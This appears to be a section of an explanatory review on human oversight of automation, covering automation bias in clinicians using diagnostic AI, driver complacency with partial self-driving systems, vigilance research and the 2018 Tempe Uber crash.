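An uncertainty display in a car mainly needs to show drivers when to get ready to take over. Helldin and colleagues tested one in 2013 with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and one group saw a continuous display of how well it could drive in those conditions.

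Drivers who saw a display of the car's uncertainty took control faster when needed, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust as a better match to the car's ability, since it could not always cope.

Another 2013 simulator study, by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also rated their trust in the system higher. Drivers responded better when shown uncertainty in both studies, but the effect on trust differed, which suggests that a rise or fall in trust is a poor way to judge a display.

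Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat and a number while the drivers did a visual search task. The drivers adjusted how much they watched the road to the car's uncertainty and took over more safely. But reading the display added to their workload and made them worse at the search task.

Whether drivers can safely adjust their attention this way depends on the level of automation. In a Level 3 car, a display that prompts the driver to look back at the road before a takeover request could be valuable. But if a display in a Level 2 car encourages the driver to look away when it shows low uncertainty, the driver could miss the errors that the car doesn't detect.

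Simulators can't settle how often that would happen, because the researchers control how well the display predicts trouble.

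## Do clinicians catch the errors of their AI systems?

Clinicians catch some of their AI systems' errors, but in most experiments they miss many, including some they would probably have avoided without the AI. They also overrule much of the AI's correct advice. People outside medicine often make both mistakes too. On average, a person working with an AI does better than a person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

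### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

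Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results varied a great deal, depending largely on which was better alone. Pairs beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One team tested the same design on several tasks, each time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though they can't confirm it with their data.

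Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options, as in most diagnosis. They may have done better when creating something, such as text or an image. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most clinics. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

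The same team has since built a version that updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone. The pattern is still the same as before, even though the studies and the kind of AI are different.

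People may be able to learn to do better than they did in these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that in most of the studies, participants were never told whether they were right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, although those studies may have differed in other ways. Many clinicians, including radiologists in breast screening, also work without prompt feedback.

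If the pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy by more as AI overtakes doctors at more tasks. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that doctors overseeing AI might make care worse, according to Medical Economics. That is a fair reading of the pooled results, provided the AI keeps working as well as it did in tests.

### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

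| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was misleading, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read, so we can't attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the AI's suggestions.

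In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans, once with an AI and once without. The AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

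Errors of omission may be just as serious as these errors of commission. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from AuntMinnie, reports a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. The study had only ten readers, from British breast screening, and a test set with far more AI errors than normal.

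Forming an opinion first doesn't always protect clinicians from an AI's errors. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, then saw the opinion of a fictitious AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the AI's opinion was correct and fell by 24 when it was wrong. After seeing the wrong opinions, the doctors were on average slightly more confident than before.

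Drafts are also hard to check. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a test in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each one.

Experienced doctors sometimes resist bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, but the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

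### Is wrong advice from an AI any worse?

Doctors who know how language models fail can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using these models and judging their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received its normal advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

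The group given the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If those scores average all six cases, and the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

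Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helps. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of whatever good advice would have added.

Zwaan, Rodman and colleagues replied that this is the ordinary effect of giving people wrong information. If they are right, the same bad advice should mislead clinicians as much when it seems to come from a colleague.

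Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether 265 physicians would catch wrong advice. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians thought it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often.

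The reply therefore looks right about the cause. Physicians in these trials struggle with wrong advice in general, and there is little sign that they are more easily misled by machines than by people. An AI's bad advice can still do more damage in practice, because the same program may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Doctors also tend to ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software often shows its answer first.

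Clinicians also differed widely in how well they resisted wrong advice. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected the wrong advice both times, and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 17% rejected it both times and 42% were wrong both times. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled, so a hospital that relies on one reviewer can't easily tell whether that person will catch the errors.

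### An AI that stops working

The AI errors discussed so far were scattered among good advice. It is worse when a system works for months and then breaks, perhaps because of a software fault or a new type of patient. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure.

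Researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany and asked them to judge whether 40 recordings of heart sounds were normal or abnormal. The recordings came with two visual displays of the sound, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. The researchers described the AI's training data and said the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

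Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. Everyone rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the recordings were normal. One group answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment. The drop therefore came from participants giving up correct answers because the AI disagreed, not from the recordings getting harder.

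Answering first did not help. In the last block, the participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is uncertain. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 27 points. It would be a mistake to conclude that answering first does harm. (Other experiments with cognitive forcing come later.)

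Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5. Among those who first answered without the AI, confidence in their own answers also fell, and sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

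The sample was less expert than the paper's description, "48 physicians", implies. Final-year medical students made up 37.5%, and another 40% were doctors still in supervised training. Only 11 were experienced doctors. The study found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced doctors it could easily have missed one.

The last block was also artificial. The AI was wrong on all ten recordings, which no plausible fault would cause, and the researchers had paired the sound with pictures from a different recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused participants instead, and its effect can't be separated from that of the bad advice. The decline over the first three blocks is more realistic. In the second and third blocks, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working unaided.

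In every block, the pair failed at least one of the two standards from the first section. Adding a person lowered accuracy from 90% to 81% when the AI was working well, and the person would have done better alone when the AI was failing.

Review in this experiment lowered accuracy by about 9 points while the AI was working and raised it by 58 when the AI was wrong about everything. Review would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were broken in more than about one case in eight. A fault that lasted that long would be a more serious problem for a hospital than its choice of reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and makers are better placed to spot such faults, because they can monitor results across many patients.

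### Learning from patients

Participants in the heart-sound procedure got no feedback on whether an answer was right. Doctors who see how their patients fare might do better. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

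| | Drug works equally for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, participants made the labels look true by following them. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. They left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. To find the error, they would have had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

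That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, because the two groups recovered equally often regardless of how participants treated them. Participants still rated the drug as fairly effective, and as more effective for the patients the AI had favoured.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could be reasonable in those circumstances, since doctors learn to follow established guidelines unless they have good reason not to. The participants came from an online survey platform, and nobody verified their qualifications. In a real clinic, they would have had a patient's history and their own knowledge to check the label against, but they would also have waited weeks for each outcome instead of seeing it immediately.

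### Overruling correct advice

The mammogram experiment is famous for its results when the suggestions were wrong, but the radiologists also chose a different category about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was correct. Putting both results into the first section's formula shows how much harm comes from overriding correct suggestions.

| AI's error rate | Inexperienced radiologists' error rate | Very experienced radiologists' error rate |
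|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 38% | 29% |
| 5% | 23% | 20% |

When working with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, the very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the AI. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would be wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as the AI, mostly from overruling correct suggestions. They would probably follow a better AI more often, so 20% is likely too high. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is also partly a matter of judgement, and not every disagreement would change a patient's care.

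In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied why radiologists gain so little from AI. They gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. On average, this did not improve their diagnoses, although more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent, though both came largely from the same image. The same shadow can mislead both a radiologist and an AI, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to both.

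The radiologists reading prostate scans and the dermatologists in the last section also followed good advice too rarely. The same has happened with physicians using language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

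The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from the model's advantage. They may have asked it poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later trials have been somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites one in which physicians received case information in stages and GPT-4 modestly improved how they handled patient care tasks.

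Doctors both follow bad advice and reject good advice, as anyone would who can't tell the two apart. Telling them apart often takes as much skill as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because a doctor can quickly look at the spot the software has marked. A language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much longer to check. No trial has yet tested Sánchez's explanation.

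### Loss of skill

A reviewer who can no longer do the task unaided will catch fewer errors. The best-known evidence that AI might cause this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the video helps while it is running. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

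Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their four Polish centres began using it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This study was observational and had no comparable centre without AI as a control. Once a clinic has the software, doctors may use it for the patients they are most worried about, which would leave easier or healthier patients for the unaided procedures. The season or the workload may also have changed. The result held after statistical adjustment for some differences between patients, but the adjustment can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

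Even if the whole drop is real, the clinics may still have found adenomas in more patients overall than they would have without AI. If the AI raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, and the rate falls by 6 points when it is off, a clinic that used it in more than about 40% of procedures would see a net gain. The loss would matter most when the software broke down or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. It would also matter if the doctor had become worse at spotting the growths that the software fails to mark.

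Sánchez searched four medical databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Schlicker's participants became less confident, but their unaided accuracy held up over the 40 recordings. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it comes from one study with a weak design.

### Error rates in the laboratory and in use

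The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most systems in use, because researchers need many errors to study how people handle them.

| Task | Share of the AI's output that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Chest X-rays | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Mammograms | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Written cases, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Heart sounds | 20 of 40 (50%) |

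The pharmacy AI in the last section is normally wrong less than 2% of the time, so these rates are at least 11 times as high. The gap is much wider for some kinds of error. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, so a radiologist who read 6,000 of those a year would find about one cancer a year among them.

At the Michigan hospital, 88% of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis tool did not have sepsis, which is worse than any result in the table. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before anyone evaluated it independently. Staff see one alert at a time, so they can't easily work out how often a system is wrong across a whole hospital.

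The laboratory results can therefore exaggerate the total harm from wrong advice, since a mistake that people nearly always follow does little damage if it rarely occurs. They don't show that doctors would catch a larger share of rare errors. The share could well be smaller, because someone who hasn't seen the system fail for months has little reason to expect it. (The next section covers why.)

Few studies have looked at what doctors do with AI advice in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. To check whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's assessments, the researchers trained a program to tell notes from consultations with PreA apart from notes from consultations without it. The program did little better than guessing, which suggests the doctors weren't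 simply copying PreA. The test doesn't measure how many of PreA's mistakes they caught.

MASAI showed that a workflow with AI can be safe, but it didn't measure whether radiologists catch the AI's errors. PRAIM may come closer, because its planned follow-up of rejected safety-net alerts should show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it had found a cancer.

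## Why do people stop watching automation that usually works?

People stop watching reliable automation largely because watching it seldom makes a difference. Each time a driver looks up from a phone and finds the car safely in its lane, the driver learns that looking up was unnecessary. Road studies show that many drivers pay less attention within a few weeks of getting this kind of automation. It is harder to tell whether this makes driving more dangerous overall, because a system that makes drivers less attentive may also make fewer mistakes.

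### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it. But they can't automate all of it, so they leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

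In research from the 1940s and 1950s, Norman Mackworth found that people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Also, if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person watching it can't check those decisions as they happen, only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who has only been watching must also work out the current state of the process, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Operators are most likely to have to step in when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

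Some drivers report this loss of skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had features ranging from reversing cameras to lane centring. One man said his wife could no longer reverse park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Over-reliance and complacency were common themes, but interviews can't show how much skill people lose.

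### Steady reliability and divided attention

The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They gave 24 people a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and fixed the faults it detected. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participant had to notice and fix it.

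For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The varying system's average reliability lay between the two constant levels, so the average alone can't explain the result. The changes in reliability seem to have kept people checking the system.

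When other participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, even when the automation's reliability was constant. This is consistent with what Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. People shift attention away from the task that seems to be running well on its own, and each uneventful stretch encourages them to shift a little more. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

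A driver using a Level 2 system has only one official task, watching the road. The driver chooses any competing tasks, such as reading messages, and these become more tempting as the driving becomes duller.

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will sometimes miss a brief failure. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the risk justified. The objection is fair for the flight simulation, where participants also had to steer and manage fuel, but it does little to excuse a driver who is watching a video.

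### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if searching is their only task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans.

| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
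| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and miss more of the targets that do appear. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses, and most of the extra misses disappeared when they let people correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then showed that correction didn't eliminate them in harder searches more like real luggage screening.

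Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

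An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no such effect, but it measured how well readers ranked images by suspicion. Readers can rank images just as well and still become less willing to call any of them abnormal.

Experiments in which an AI is wrong in a quarter or half of cases may therefore exaggerate how many of its errors clinicians would catch in practice. Cancers were far rarer among the mammograms tagged normal in PRAIM than targets were in any of these searches, so we can't tell from the searches what share of such cancers radiologists miss. People used to a good system can also take longer to notice that it has broken, as with the physicians who didn't notice that a heart-sound AI was failing.

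### Can a safer system be more dangerous?

A system that fails less often can be safer overall even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures. In the luggage experiment, when tools became 50 times rarer, people missed about four times the share of them, but the number missed per 1,000 images still fell from 35 to 3.

Total risk can also rise. The earlier formula for crashes caused by the car's errors was *r*(1 − *c*), where *r* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors the driver catches. If *r* falls to a tenth of its old value, total risk falls only if the share the driver misses grows less than tenfold. The figures below are invented.

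| Dangerous errors per million miles | Driver catches | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 3 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 |

Suppose a driver catches 99% of a car's errors, and an improved version of the car makes a tenth as many. The crash rate halves if the driver now catches 95% of the errors, but triples if the driver catches only 70%. The more attentive the driver was to begin with, the more a lapse in attention can raise the crash rate. A driver who already missed 30% of errors would crash less in the improved car even while asleep, because missing every error is only about a threefold increase. A driver who missed only 1% could easily start missing 10%, which would cancel the improvement.

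In the flight simulation, constant reliability nearly quadrupled the share of failures people missed, from 18% to 67%. If the share of errors that drivers miss rose by the same factor, a car would have to make fewer than about a quarter as many errors for the number missed to fall. The two situations are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows that a modest improvement in a car's reliability could increase the number of errors drivers miss.

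The last row describes a car that needs no supervision. The most dangerous stage comes before that, when the car works well enough that people stop watching it but still needs their supervision.

### Drivers over their first weeks

IIHS, the insurers' research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 partial automation system, for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from a second coding of the video, which the researchers did after finding errors in the first. With ten drivers, neither figure is precise.

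In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) used the same method with groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. Two groups became more distracted or more likely to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The third group was often distracted or hands-free from the beginning. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this group may have driven more on roads where the system works well, and so had less reason to watch it.

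The most detailed study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. It examined what they did around each of 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. Autopilot measured attention only by force on the steering wheel. The first reminder was a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen, which could last about 15 seconds before a sound followed, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel over 400 metres.

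| Reminders per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the silent stage | 262 | 331 | 26% more |
| Went further | 4.2 | 1.5 | 64% fewer |

The drivers had learned the schedule of reminders, and they let the first, silent one appear more often but usually responded before the sound. Around these silent reminders, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly as before, in 2.6 seconds on average, but took it off about a second sooner once the reminder ended.

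The 26% rise probably understates the change. In the first week, 80% of reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. With the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

Four of the 14 drivers went far enough that their cars locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to one driver. Nine lockouts came in the first week and only one in the last, so the penalty may have worked, though drivers might also have learned to avoid it without paying more attention.

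Mueller and colleagues measured behaviour only around reminders, so they can't say how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. The drivers were also new to the car itself, and 12 of the 14 were men. The study also doesn't show whether many short lapses are more dangerous than a few long ones.

### Evidence that drivers stay attentive

Other studies are more reassuring. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found in an experiment that Level 2 automation increased drivers' workload, and suggested that they may have been paying more attention than when driving manually. The experiment measured workload by how drivers responded to an unrelated signal. Slow responses can mean that drivers are busy with the road, but they might also mean that drivers are less alert.

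*FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, from the German car industry association (VDA), compared Level 2 systems with and without a requirement to hold the wheel. When the system monitored where drivers looked, hands-free drivers watched the road at least as much as hands-on drivers and took no longer to intervene. This supports the European decision to allow hands-free driving with eye monitoring. But both groups used Level 2 systems, so the study doesn't show that either group watched the road as well as people driving manually.

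### When the car gives no warning

Road studies rarely capture a driver's response to a serious failure, so researchers stage failures in simulators. At the Technical University of Munich, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives with a Level 2 system over about two weeks. The simulated car warned them if they looked away for five seconds straight, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car failed to slow down for a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barrier without warning the driver. At 30 km/h, the driver had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barrier.

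The system had worked perfectly until then for 22 of the participants, and it had prompted the other 23 to take over five times in every drive, for example at a difficult left turn.

| | System had worked perfectly | System had often asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

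Drivers whose system had asked for help trusted it less and reacted significantly sooner. This resembles the flight simulation, in which a system that changed kept people alert. But the researchers ran the two driving studies months apart and didn't assign people to them at random. We also can't tell from the crashes whether repeated use made anyone worse, because every participant met the failure on the fifth drive, and someone on their first drive might have hit the barrier too.

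Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout. Individual glances seemed to get longer over the first four drives, but the researchers didn't test that change statistically. The warnings may have limited any increase in the time drivers spent looking away.

In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 people rated their trust before, during and after a session with Level 2 automation. Average trust rose from 54 to 68 out of 100, with nearly all of the rise occurring by the end of a short practice drive, before the main 15-minute drive. People whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, but the link was weak and explained about 9% of the variation. The researchers asked about mind-wandering only once, at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that attention fell over time.

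Drivers who watch the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. An eye-tracking camera would have classified these drivers as attentive, which is a serious problem for rules that treat looking at the road as supervision.

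### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers usually respond quickly when an alarm signals them to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and were faster in urgent situations and after practice.

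Average response times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take control at their own pace, some took nearly 26 seconds. In the Japanese experiment, the typical driver responded to emergency braking ahead in two to three seconds, but one took 22.9 seconds.

Drivers who respond may also still drive poorly at first. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of steering. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

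Most people can therefore look up from a film and take the wheel within the ten seconds that the UN rules give Level 3 drivers. Some need longer, and many of those who respond in time will drive poorly at first. The car's automatic stop protects drivers who don't respond, but does little for those who take over and steer badly.

When an alarm tells drivers to take over, experience with the automation doesn't seem to slow their response. In a simulator study of 26 drivers, response times didn't change significantly over four requests to take over, though drivers who trusted the car more got more of a side task done. In a Level 2 car, the driver often has to notice the problem without an alarm, and that can take much longer than moving a foot to the brake.

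### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings the following year in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

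The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent braking for false alarms. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving.

The supervisor had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It named the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to watch the road.

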